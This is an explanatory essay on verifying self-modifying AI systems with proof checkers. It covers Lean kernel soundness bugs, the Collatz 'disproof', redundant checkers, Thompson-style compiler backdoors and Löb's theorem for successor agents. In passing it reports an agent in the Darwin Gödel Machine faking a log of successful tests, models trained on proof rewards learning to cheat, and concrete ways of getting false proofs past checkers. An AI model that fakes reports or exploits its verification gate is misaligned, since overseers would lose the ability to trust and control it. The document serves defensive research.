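*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines a proof checker with an agent that rewrites itself in the style of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The agent tries to prove theorems in Lean. It can change its prompts, its tools, the way it works through a problem and the procedure it uses to change itself. It can't change the runtime, the program that runs Lean and keeps the scores.

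The runtime ignores what the agent reports about its own success, so a fake log of successful tests, like the one an agent wrote in the Darwin Gödel Machine, would not help it. The runtime takes the original statement of the theorem, adds the agent's proof and checks the two together. It rejects proofs that contain "sorry" or "admit", which let a Lean user leave a gap to fill in later. It also rejects any command that could replace the theorem with an easier one. The agent's code runs as a separate process on a copy of its files. If that code changes the files that do the checking, the runtime reverses or rejects the change.

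The first agent made one attempt at each theorem and could not correct mistakes. As later agents improved, the system substituted new problems for those that every agent could solve, and moved to a harder level once the best agent solved at least 70% of the current level. After 15 generations, the best agent proved 45.1% of 244 problems that the system had never used for selection, compared with 12.7% for the first agent. In a second run with fixed training problems, the best result was 32.0%.

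The comparison between the two runs is slightly uneven because Li and colleagues tested nine agents from the first run and only two from the second. They also did each run only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary. A hand-designed proof system using a different language model has solved 99.2% of the same problems.

Most of the successful changes were modest. Agents learned to read Lean's error messages and try again. They also learned to look up the names of known theorems before using them, because the language model often invented names. More elaborate agents divided a theorem into smaller ones, but they often failed to combine these into a proof of the original theorem.

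Lean's proofs cover the theorems that an agent solves, not the agent's changes to itself. To be accepted, a new agent only has to pass basic tests to check that its code runs. Its score then affects how often the system chooses it as a parent. This score is very hard to fake, but the system can still accept a worse agent. One from the ninth generation solved 11.9% of the held-out problems, fewer than the run's initial agent.

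### What the policy leaves out

Necula and Lee's policy protects only the kernel, so a packet filter can satisfy it while rejecting every packet or accepting the wrong ones. Someone who wants a guarantee that the filter works has to specify which packets it should accept and prove separately that it meets that specification.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions that the filter's author cannot check. The precondition states that every packet is at least 64 bytes long, so a filter may read the first 64 bytes without checking the length. If the kernel passed it a shorter packet, a filter with a valid proof could still read past the end. Necula and Lee's processor model also leaves out the cache, timing and interrupts. They argued that a complete model would be very complex and hard to trust.

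Similar gaps appear in current work on Linux. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes a proof about part of Binder, a driver that passes messages between programs. The theorem covers only the code that unpacks incoming data, not the rest of a message's path. It also applies to a remodelled version of the driver rather than the original source, with added checks that the two lay out data in memory the same way.

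In *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, Fink (2026) proposes a checker that would receive the loop invariants along with the program, so the kernel would no longer have to search for them. Fink calls the shared safety policy "a central design problem". A policy for eBPF has to cover much more than memory. It must describe every instruction, every kernel function a program may call and every resource the kernel manages, and it must be updated as these change.

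The checker can't detect a missing rule. The scheduler's policy might require a new sorting routine to return every job in the right order. A routine that does this and also sends a copy of the list to another computer would pass with a valid proof. The designers can add a rule against this once they think of it, but a proof under the old policy doesn't show whether the new rule is right. Similarly, when Linux adds a function that eBPF programs can call, someone has to write the rule for using it safely, and if that rule allows too much, unsafe programs will have valid proofs.

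## Errors in the proof checker and in the tools that build it

A bad change can get through with a valid proof if the policy has a gap. Even when the policy is carefully written, a soundness bug in the proof checker can let a bad change through with an invalid proof. People who look for such bugs usually try to make the checker accept a proof of "False", a statement that is false by definition. Every statement follows from False, so a proposer who can prove it can also prove that any change is safe.

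### The soundness bugs of 2026

In March 2026, Stérin used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to search for proofs of False in two widely used proof assistants, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean. The search produced seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official checker, called the kernel.

In July, Lean 4.32.1 fixed a soundness bug that, according to Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Programs embedded in a Lean file can run while Lean processes it, and one could use the bug to make the checker accept any theorem. This added little danger in practice, because a hostile program running in the same process as the checker could already subvert it by cruder means. Comparator, which the bug did not affect, is the tool to use for proofs from strangers. It processes the file in isolation, exports the finished proof as plain data, and checks that it proves the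 intended theorem.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI, and Lean accepted it because of a bug. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura (2026), traced the error to how the checker handled certain data types. Lean users can define a type by listing the ways to build its members. A tree, for example, might be a label together with a list of smaller trees. Because the type being defined appears inside another type, the list, the checker generates an auxiliary type. Some types have a parameter that none of their data uses. Such a parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the checker never examined what the user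 had put there. An ill-formed expression in that position was enough to prove False. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the expression, but Kumar's file sent the definition directly to the checker.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later. Some users suggested that Lean should stop files from sending definitions directly to the checker, but de Moura rejected the idea because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files by hand or alter its memory. The checker has to reject bad input whatever program produced it, and so does an update gate that takes proofs from an untrusted proposer.

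Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the Lean developers search for more mistakes, using an AI model specialised in cybersecurity. Lean's August release notes list five definite soundness bugs, two of which could also make comparator accept a false proof. The September notes add three more ways to prove False, all of which Selsam found with OpenAI's internal models.

One of the September bugs came from a shortcut for deciding whether two expressions are equal by definition, which the checker does often. Its test never accepts a false equality, but it sometimes misses a true one. To save time, the checker grouped expressions it had found equal. If it had matched a with b and b with c, it treated a and c as equal, even if a direct test would have failed. Its answers therefore depended on the order of earlier tests, and a specially built file could exploit this to create a definition whose type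 did not match the way it computed. The checker now stores each pair separately.

Another error was in the runtime, the supporting code that manages memory for Lean programs. The runtime uses a 32-bit counter to track how many references there are to each piece of data, and frees the data when nothing needs it. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a file could make this counter overflow. The runtime could then free data that the checker was still using, and an attacker could use the resulting corruption to produce a proof of False.

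All three September bugs required deliberately constructed input, so they were not a concern for mathematicians checking their own work. They matter to anyone who checks proofs from an untrusted source, which is what an update gate does.

### Why two checkers may not be enough

Kumar's disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. A second checker can be a very strong safeguard against bad proofs that turn up by chance. If each checker wrongly accepts one bad proof in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both accept only one in a million. This calculation doesn't apply to the Collatz file, which combined two unrelated bugs.

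Unlike Lean's checker, nanoda did examine the expression in the unused parameter, but the version that accepted the proof had its own bug. When an expression extracted a field from a record, nanoda didn't verify the name of the record's type. The file put an expression of this kind in the unused parameter. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the fix was about a week old, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. De Moura reports that Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

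An attacker who knows a bug in each checker and can exploit both in one proof will get that proof accepted every time. An attacker who knows nothing about the bugs can still keep trying. If each bad proof has a one-in-a-million chance of passing both checkers, a proposer that submits 10,000 different bad proofs a day has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted within 100 days. A proposer that reads the checkers' source code, or learns from which proofs they reject, could succeed much sooner.

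The errors may not be independent either. According to Lean's notes for version 4.33.1, the official checker sometimes couldn't tell whether an expression was a proposition, and answered "no" instead of rejecting the expression. Selsam's false proof based on this bug passed nanoda too. The Collatz proof needed two different bugs, so *The Industrialization of Noise*, by Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton (2026), is wrong to blame nanoda's failure in that case on blind spots it shared with Lean's checker. But a third checker, lean4lean, had the official checker's Collatz bug because its code for these data types was a port of the official code.

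If two proof checkers each accept one bad proof in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both accept one bad proof in a million. Even a modest overlap in their errors raises that rate sharply. If the second checker accepts one in ten of the bad proofs that the first accepts, both accept one bad proof in 10,000, which is a hundred times as many.

Overlap between checkers is hard to avoid because Lean has no complete written definition of its logic. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a Lean programmer named Thomas complains that the logic is in effect whatever the official checker accepts. Anyone who writes a second checker has to consult the official one and may copy its mistakes.

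Thomas and his co-author, Max, have bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof will pass comparator and then survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean users. Max thinks it will. AI companies have good reason to reward models in training for proofs that Lean accepts, and such training often teaches models to cheat. Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks that exploits are too fragile to survive several kinds of inspection. For example, writing the bad definition in the Collatz file as ordinary source code immediately produces an error.

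Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, is more sceptical about second checkers in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He compares them to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere but that then fails to start, and he knew of no case in which one had caught a false proof that the first checker accepted. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the bugs that Selsam had found so far. Those bugs came from tests, not from false proofs that anyone had relied on, but they show that a second checker can catch errors in the first. Nobody can put a figure like one in a million on this protection when the proposer is searching for a way to get a false proof accepted.

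### Leaving features out of the checker

Paulson would rather make the checker simpler. Lean's and Rocq's checkers have built-in rules for defining data types. Isabelle and HOL Light, another proof assistant, start with a much smaller logic and construct data types from it. For instance, one can define the natural numbers as the smallest set that contains 0 and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n. The code for these constructions is outside the checker, so a mistake in it leads to a failed proof instead of a false theorem.

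Constructing features within a small logic is laborious, so designers are tempted to build them into the logic instead. Even a small logic doesn't guarantee a correct checker, and Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs.

Isabelle and HOL Light also avoid storing proofs. Only a few trusted functions can create a theorem, so once a theorem exists, the system doesn't need a record of how it was proved. This saves a lot of memory, but it doesn't suit a gate that receives proofs from outside. Such a gate needs a file it can check without running the proposer's code, such as a stored proof.

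### Thirteen bugs in a checker for Linux

A checker with simple logic can still have serious bugs. The eBPF Certificate Framework's checker only has to handle formulas about true-or-false values and fixed-size numbers. Cai and colleagues, at Rutgers University, found 13 bugs in it while trying to describe it formally in Lean.

Some of the proof checker's rules for rewriting formulas were mathematically wrong. For some kinds of step, the checker read the premises but accepted whatever conclusion the proposer had written. Even the 852-byte proof about the 800-byte buffer contains one unchecked step. Other bugs made Linux access memory out of bounds. Cai and colleagues forged certificates that "refuted" formulas that have solutions, which would let an unsafe program pass a safety check.

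To build their replacement, Keel, they first wrote the checker as a mathematical function in Lean and proved that it accepts a refutation only if the formula has no solution. Then they wrote a version in a small subset of C and proved that it follows the mathematical one, never misuses memory, and frees everything it allocates. The rewriting rules are in a separate table, so a developer who adds a rule has to prove only that rule correct.

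Keel also limits its own use of time and memory. It starts with a counter for each, set in proportion to the size of the input, and reduces the counters as it works. A malicious certificate therefore can't keep the computer busy indefinitely.

Even with these guarantees, Keel is 1.3 times as fast as the old checker overall when run inside Linux, and twice as fast on the slowest 1.4% of certificates. In a test on 1,891 certificates, it accepted everything the old checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones that the old checker had rejected, and it rejected the forgeries.

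Keel's trusted base still includes the part of Linux that writes the formula, because a correct refutation of the wrong formula proves nothing useful. It also includes the C compiler, the program that prints the verified version as C text, and the proofs' definitions of arithmetic, of the subset of C and of the Linux functions that Keel calls. The proofs also depend on Lean's checker, but its bugs are probably a small risk here because exploiting them takes deliberate effort and Cai and colleagues had no reason to try.

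### Proofs that reach the machine code

Two other projects removed the compiler from the trusted base by proving theorems about the checker's machine code.

The first, Milawa, is a theorem prover that Jared Davis wrote in Lisp. It starts with a small checker that accepts only very simple steps. Proofs built from these steps are extremely long, so Milawa can switch to a checker that allows larger ones. Before each switch, the current checker must verify a proof that every statement the new checker will accept also has a proof in the current one. Davis repeated this to build a series of increasingly powerful checkers, each approved by the one before. The scheduler could use the same method to approve a faster proof checker, as long as the new one can't prove anything the old one couldn't.

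Myreen and Davis later proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that its first checker follows that logic, and that the machine code of the underlying Lisp system runs the checker correctly. They checked this proof with another proof assistant, HOL4.

The second project, Candle, which Kumar helped create, is a verified version of HOL Light. It runs on CakeML, a version of the programming language ML. CakeML's compiler comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code specifies. Candle's developers combined this proof with one about the checker to show that the machine code produces only true theorems when it runs. The result depends on an assumption about set theory, on HOL4's own checker and on an accurate description of the processor.

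Lean's verified checkers have not been verified down to machine code. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean is a checker with an unfinished proof that it follows Lean's logic. In August, the proof didn't yet cover the data types involved in the Collatz bug. De Moura thinks anyone trying to complete that part would have found the bug, because the proof would have failed.

By October, Lean had a different verified checker, con-leche, announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Claude models wrote the checker and its proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which is a collection of sets in which all of it is true. False has no such model, so con-leche never accepts a proof of False, provided that the set theory is consistent. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, a mathematics library with 2.5 million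 lines, in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using 31% fewer instructions than the official checker.

A bug in the official checker, which verified con-leche's proof, could in principle have let a faulty proof through. This risk deserves more attention than it does with Keel, because a model that has learned to exploit checkers could exploit one without its supervisor knowing. Checking the same proof with other programs, such as nanoda, reduces the risk.

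Con-leche's proof also assumes that Lean's compiler and runtime work correctly. To guard against errors in these, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to have the same bug, so if a bug in one lets a false proof through, the other version should reject it. Users can now run a single command that rechecks a proof with con-leche, con-ron, nanoda, lean4lean and a variant of the official checker that stops if it detects corrupted memory. De Moura concedes that this rechecking doesn't yet scale to the largest Lean projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

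### Bugs outside the proofs

There was already evidence in April that Lean's runtime needed this attention. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (Gopinathan, 2026) describes tests of lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified. One of the program's main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data of less than a gigabyte returns the original data.

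Gopinathan removed the proofs and documentation so that a Claude agent wouldn't assume the code was correct, then told the agent to look for faults. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether it crashes. In nearly 106 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

The first bug was in Lean's runtime, which needs n + 24 bytes to store an array of n bytes. A 64-bit number can't exceed 2⁶⁴ − 1, and adding 1 to that takes it back to 0. When a program requested an array of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the runtime therefore reserved only 23 bytes, and the program could then write far more data than would fit. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size in its header was enough to trigger the bug. Every Lean program that used such arrays relied on this faulty code, regardless of what had been proved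 about the program.

The second bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP headers, about which the agents had proved nothing. The code used the size given in the header without checking it, so a tiny file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows that a compiler error can also lead directly to a false theorem. Lean can work out the value of an expression from its logical definition, or compile the expression and run it. The company found that the two methods disagreed on a function that extracts part of a text. When the function was asked for one byte at an enormous position, its definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the entire original text. Together, the two results imply that an empty text is the same as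 a non-empty one, and from this contradiction the company derived a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Lean's checker was not at fault. A proof that uses compiled code in this way adds an axiom stating that the code's result is correct, and Lean shows this axiom if the user asks what a theorem depends on. An update gate can guard against such errors by rejecting any proof that depends on an axiom outside a short approved list.

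### Thompson's compiler

The compiler errors described so far were accidents. In 1984, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how someone could deliberately put a fault in a compiler without leaving a trace in its source code.

Suppose an attacker alters the scheduler's compiler in two ways. When it compiles the proof checker, it adds an instruction to accept any proof that contains a secret phrase. When it compiles a new copy of itself, it adds both alterations to the copy. The attacker then restores the compiler's original source code but keeps the altered executable.

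Anyone who reads the source code of the checker and the compiler will now find nothing wrong. Rebuilding the compiler from its clean source doesn't help, because the altered compiler does the rebuilding and puts both alterations back. Proving the checker's source code correct doesn't help either, because that code is already correct.

DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument to Lean and conclude that formal verification only hides the need for trust, because users still have to trust the checker, the compiler that built it and the operating system underneath. They are right that something must always be trusted, but they treat every trusted base as equally bad. A trusted base can be made smaller, or part of it can be tested against something an attacker is unlikely to have altered.

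### Diverse double-compiling

David Wheeler developed a test for Thompson's kind of alteration, called diverse double-compiling. Let A be the compiler under suspicion and s its source code. In the simplest case, compiling s with A produces an exact copy of A. The test also needs a second compiler, T, from a different source:

1. Compile s with T, and call the result X.
2. Compile s with X, and call the result Y.
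3. Compare Y with A, byte by byte.

X will usually look very different from A, because T generates machine code in its own way. But if T compiled s correctly, X behaves as s describes. If A is also a correct compilation of s, it behaves the same way. X and A must then produce the same output when they compile s, so Y is identical to A. If A has a hidden alteration that it adds to every copy, Y won't contain it, and the comparison will show a difference.

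The test assumes that T compiles s correctly and that the computers running the test don't interfere. T can be slow, fail on other programs or contain a back door, as long as it still compiles s correctly. Compilation must also be repeatable, because a compiler that writes the current time into its output would fail the comparison for a harmless reason.

Wheeler used the test successfully on GCC, a large and widely used compiler. A match shows that the machine code corresponds to the source code, but the source code could still contain bugs or a back door, which people have to look for by reading it.

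Diverse double-compiling, like rechecking with nanoda, depends on having two different programs. The Collatz file could exploit a particular version of nanoda because that version was already public. With compilers, however, the tester can choose T, or write a new compiler for the purpose, after the attacker has finished altering A. The attacker would have had to guess which compiler the tester would use and alter that too.

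### Building the compiler from a small start

Another response is to avoid inheriting a compiler whose history nobody knows. CakeML's developers used HOL4 to apply the compiler's definition to its own source code by logical inference. This produced the machine code and a theorem that it is a correct translation. No ordinary compiler produced that code, so none could insert anything into it directly. An altered compiler might still have damaged HOL4, but to affect CakeML it would have had to make HOL4 accept a false theorem about it.

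GNU Guix, a system for building and installing software, uses an approach that doesn't need proofs. In 2023, its developers reduced the starting point of their builds to a 357-byte program that converts hexadecimal digits into machine code. A person can check the whole program by hand. The developers use it to build a slightly more capable translator, then an assembler, a simple C compiler, and eventually GCC.

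This removes the dependence on a large inherited compiler that could contain a hidden alteration. But it does not address ordinary mistakes in the source code, and the operating system and the tool that runs the build remain in the trusted base.

### Shrink, verify, diversify, isolate

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) lists three ways to deal with possible errors in a checker: recheck its results with an independent checker, prove it correct in another theory, or keep it small enough for people to check. Someone building an update gate should probably start by keeping the checker small.

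Someone has to read every feature of a checker and prove it correct, and the Collatz bug was in a complicated feature that lean4lean's proof had not yet covered. The scheduler's checker needs arithmetic and lists, but it can do without compiled evaluation and elaborate data types. Leaving those out will make proofs longer, but the proposer has to do that extra work.

A small checker is easier to verify. The proof of its correctness should cover the machine code where possible, because a proof about the source code doesn't rule out errors in the compiler or runtime. The proof should also be done in a well-tested proof assistant, since an error in the assistant could make the proof invalid.

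A second checker can catch mistakes in whatever the proof assumed. For example, Lean's developers discovered that older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, contained bugs that could make Lean accept incorrect results. A checker that doesn't use GMP would catch these errors. The second checker should therefore use a different compiler and different libraries, and preferably have a different author. The gate should accept a change only if both checkers approve it. It will sometimes reject a good change because one checker is faulty, but Lean's developers point out that a disagreement also exposes a bug that running either checker alone would have missed.

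This work is wasted if the system can rewrite the checker afterwards. The checker therefore needs the same isolation as a gate that runs tests, and that isolation must also cover the compiler, the runtime, the libraries, the list of permitted axioms and the settings that decide which checkers run.

The builder shouldn't freeze the checker forever. The version of the nanoda checker that accepted the Collatz disproof was only about a week out of date. Someone outside the system has to be able to install a corrected version and then recheck the changes that the old one approved.

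## Why a system cannot certify its own reasoning

The correctness proofs for Candle and con-leche both depend on an assumption about set theory that more careful work could not have removed. A system can prove that its checker follows the rules of a logic, but if it reasons in that same logic, it generally can't prove that the rules lead only to true conclusions.

### Correct code and true conclusions

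Let L be the logic that the scheduler's proof checker uses. Two claims about the checker are easy to confuse:

- The checker's code implements L, so it accepts a proof only if every step follows L's rules.
- Everything L proves is true.

The first claim is about what a program does, and the scheduler can prove it in L, much as it would prove that a sorting routine keeps every job. The second claim is the *reflection principle* for L, and it doesn't follow from the first. Suppose someone adds an axiom to L stating that every sorting routine keeps every job. A checker can implement the new logic correctly and still accept a one-line proof that a routine keeps every job, even if the routine discards them all.

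A bad axiom can also be much harder to spot, because two axioms that look harmless may contradict each other. If they do, every statement has a proof, including False. A logic is consistent if it has no proof of False, so consistency is the least we should require of L.

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, shows that if the logic L is consistent and can express a certain amount of arithmetic, it cannot prove even its own consistency. The usual proofs require L to handle addition, multiplication and a limited form of induction. The theorem does not apply to a logic with addition alone, but such a logic is too weak to describe programs and proofs, so it is no use for an update gate.

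According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the theorem concerns only what a particular system can derive, and mathematicians can often establish a theory's consistency by other means. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that L's consistency is doubtful. A consistency proof inside L would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent logic proves every statement, including its own consistency.

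### Notation for provability

Logicians write □A for "L has a proof of A". L can express this because we can number every formula and proof, so checking a proof becomes a calculation with whole numbers. The arrow → means "implies", and ⊥ stands for False. The reflection principle for L is □A → A, for every statement A. If A is ⊥, this becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which is another way to write that L is consistent.

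The logician Martin Löb identified three facts about provability, now known as the derivability conditions:

1. If L proves A, then L proves □A. Anyone who has a proof can check it step by step, and L can carry out the same check.
2. L proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given a proof of "A implies B" and a proof of A, we can join them to get a proof of B.
3. L proves □A → □□A. This is the first condition again, but now as a theorem of L.

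### Löb's theorem

Löb's 1955 theorem is that if L proves □A → A, then L proves A. So L can prove "if A has a proof in L, then A is true" only when it can already prove A.

The proof needs a sentence S that refers to itself, just as the program q in the argument about update gates contained its own text. Gödel's diagonal lemma gives an S that L proves equivalent to "if S has a proof, then A". L proves each line below. The derivation follows the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, with a few steps written out.

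| Line | Statement | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → A | If A has a proof, A is true. | Assumption |
| 2 | S ↔ (□S → A) | S is equivalent to "if S has a proof, then A". | Diagonal lemma |
| 3 | □(S → (□S → A)) | One half of line 2 has a proof. | Condition 1, line 2 |
| 4 | □S → □(□S → A) | If S has a proof, so does "if S has a proof, then A". | Condition 2, line 3 |
| 5 | □S → (□□S → □A) | If S has a proof, and □S has one too, then A has a proof. | Condition 2, line 4 |
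| 6 | □S → □□S | If S has a proof, so does □S. | Condition 3 |
| 7 | □S → □A | If S has a proof, A has a proof. | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □S → A | If S has a proof, A is true. | Lines 7 and 1 |
| 9 | S | S is true. | Lines 8 and 2 |
| 10 | □S | S has a proof. | Condition 1, line 9 |
| 11 | A | A is true. | Lines 8 and 10 |

Lines 2 to 7 hold for any statement A, true or false. The assumption in line 1 is first used in line 8, where it lets us replace "A has a proof" with "A is true".

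Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when A is ⊥. If L proved its own consistency, which is the statement □⊥ → ⊥, it would also prove ⊥ and so be inconsistent.

Löb's theorem is more informative because it covers every statement separately. Even within a limited class of statements, such as those about sorting routines, L can prove the reflection principle only for the statements it can already prove. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved at the time. If L could prove the seemingly harmless statement that the hypothesis is true if it has a proof, then L could prove the hypothesis itself, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

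### Shorter proofs and weaker beliefs

A real gate accepts proofs only up to some maximum length, so it might need only a weaker principle: if A has a proof of at most k symbols, then A is true. For any fixed k, L can prove this by checking whether each text of up to k symbols proves A. But the number of texts grows exponentially with k, so this method is useless for proofs of realistic length.

A short argument covering every length limit at once would be more useful, but the 2016 work proves a version of Löb's theorem that applies to such an argument. Roughly, suppose L proves for every k that a statement p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof within a length limit that grows with k. Then L proves p(k) for every sufficiently large k. The original derivation assumed that L can verify any proof with a second proof whose length is at most proportional to the first's. *Formalization, Transparency,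 and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that a polynomial bound is enough, and proves this bound instead of assuming it.

Another option is to give up one of the derivability conditions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that hold no contradictory beliefs but don't always know what they believe. The third condition fails for such beliefs, so the proof in the table stops at line 5 and Löb's theorem doesn't follow. This may describe people realistically, but it doesn't help a gate that accepts changes based on proofs in L. Provability in L satisfies all three conditions, so the designer can't drop one.

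### The successor argument

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applied Löb's theorem to systems that build their own successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an agent that would approve building another agent much like itself, which would approve another, and so on, like a repeating pattern of tiles. In the most straightforward design, the agent can't approve even the first successor, a problem they called the Löbian obstacle.

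Suppose agent A takes an action only if it has a proof in L that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build agent B, which follows the same rule with a logic M. Building B is itself an action, so A needs a proof that it is safe. The natural argument has three steps:

1. B takes an action only if M proves that the action is safe.
2. If M proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, every action B takes is safe.

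A can establish the first step by examining B's code. The second step is the reflection principle for M, limited to statements about safety. If M is L, then by Löb's theorem A can prove this step only if L already proves that every action B might consider is safe, in which case B would not need to check anything.

A could avoid the second step by working out everything B will do and proving each action safe. But if A could do that, it could take the same actions itself, and there would be little reason to build B. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper on this difficulty, which its authors call Vingean reflection: an agent has to reason reliably about future versions of itself that may be much more intelligent. It has to approve the way they make decisions without knowing what the decisions will be. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of this work took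 place.)

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, analyzed a version with expected utility. Their agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component suggests alternatives, each with a proof that it is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if it is valid. Otherwise, it takes the default.

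We can easily see that this agent never does worse than its default if everything its logic proves is true. The agent can't use the same argument to justify a successor with the same design, because it can't prove that everything its logic proves is true. If it could, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove that every action open to the successor is at least as good as the successor's default.

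How much this matters depends on what the gate requires. If a successor only has to do at least as well as the current program, the gate can approve an exact copy, because the two behave identically. But a successor with a faster method of finding proofs will find some that the current program would have missed, and act on them. To show that those extra actions are safe, the gate needs the reflection principle again.

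### Ten handovers

The obstacle disappears if the successor B uses a weaker logic than the agent A. Let L₀ be an ordinary logic, such as standard set theory. Let L₁ be L₀ with an added axiom for each statement S, "if L₀ proves S, then S is true". These axioms form the reflection principle for L₀. L₂ adds the same kind of axioms about L₁, and so on. Each logic can prove the reflection principle for the one below it, so an agent that uses L₁₀ can approve a successor that uses L₉.

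That successor can approve one that uses L₈, and the tenth handover produces an agent that uses L₀. The sequence of successors ends there, because L₀ doesn't have the reflection principle for any weaker logic. Fallenstein and Soares start their example at level 7 and get seven rewrites, which they don't find "particularly satisfactory".

Starting at a higher level only delays the end of the line of successors. A system that starts at level 1,000,000 and hands over once a second runs out of levels in less than twelve days. A system could instead start with a logic above all the finite levels, but its first successor would need a lower level, which must be finite. If that successor gets level one billion, the line ends a billion handovers later. Higher infinite levels don't help, because every descending sequence of such levels is finite.

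The system also loses some of its ability to prove things at each handover. For example, L₄ can prove that L₃ is consistent, while L₃ cannot. A later version may therefore have to reject a change that an earlier version could have proved safe.

If everything L₀ proves is true, then the axioms added to make L₁ are true as well, and so are those added at every later level. A builder who accepts L₀ therefore has good reason to accept L₁₀. An agent that uses L₀ can't reach that conclusion, because L₀ can't prove the premise that everything it proves is true.

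Standard set theory, known as ZFC, has a similar gap. It has infinitely many axioms. According to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), ZFC can prove that any particular finite set of these axioms is consistent, and it can even prove that such a proof exists for every finite set. But it can't prove that every finite set is consistent, because that would require moving from "this has a proof" to "this is true" for all of them at once. Since any one proof uses only finitely many axioms, ZFC would then have proved its own consistency.

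More elaborate constructions avoid the descent, but they bring difficulties of their own.

### What the obstacle is not

The successor argument starts by requiring a proof of safety for every change, and this requirement fails to approve some changes that look obviously safe. People often take the Löbian obstacle to be only that some safe changes have no proof of safety. In online discussions of the 2013 work, one critic proposed the same requirement and thought it no great loss if it ruled out safe changes that nobody could prove safe.

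A proposer can avoid the limits that Moser and colleagues proved by submitting only programs that are easy to analyse, but that isn't enough to avoid the Löbian obstacle. Even if B's code is short and clear, and A has a complete proof that B acts only on valid proofs, A can't infer "this is safe" from "B will have a proof that this is safe" for proofs A hasn't seen.

The obstacle therefore blocks only one kind of proof about a successor. If B can take only twenty actions, and A can prove each of them safe, A can approve B without the reflection principle. Most software verification also does without it. The proof about Ebner's JavaScript engine, for instance, covers the code the engine will generate by analysing the generator, and the engine doesn't reason about its own safety.

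Critics with experience in program analysis drew on examples like this in the same discussions. Engineers in that field verify complicated systems without running into Löb's theorem, and the critics wanted a concrete case in which it caused trouble. Defenders replied that current methods depend on knowing the details of a particular program. If a system writes its successor, and that successor writes another, nobody at the start can know the details of the thousandth version, so any assurance about it has to come from the way each version approves the next.

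### Approving each action separately

One way around the obstacle is to let B think but not act. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), by Nik Weaver, suggests this for an agent that would otherwise have to approve a successor in advance. In the simplest version, B sends A a proposed action and a proof in L that the action is safe. A checks the proof and then acts. A doesn't need the reflection principle because it has the proof itself, which is what its rule requires.

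This is proof-carrying code with B as the proposer, and B can be much better than A at finding proofs. But A has to keep running as long as B does and check every action. Checking the largest eBPF proofs, for example, would take too long for a scheduler that starts a job every second. B also gains nothing from a stronger logic, because A accepts only proofs in L.

### Freezing the logic

Another option is to let the system change almost everything except the logic L and the rule that requires proofs. The builder decides once, from outside the system, that L is trustworthy. The gate then accepts a change if L proves that the new part meets its specification and that the change keeps the proof requirement.

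This gate avoids the obstacle because it needs only a proof that the successor will keep requiring proofs of safety, not a proof that everything the successor does will be safe. Like the first step of the successor argument, this is a claim about code. The builder supplies the second step by accepting that whatever L proves is true. If the builder is right about L and the checker has no bugs, every version in the line meets the specification, however many there are.

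When a system changes its checker's code but keeps the same logic, Milawa's method still works, because it requires only that everything the new checker accepts also has a proof that the old one accepts.

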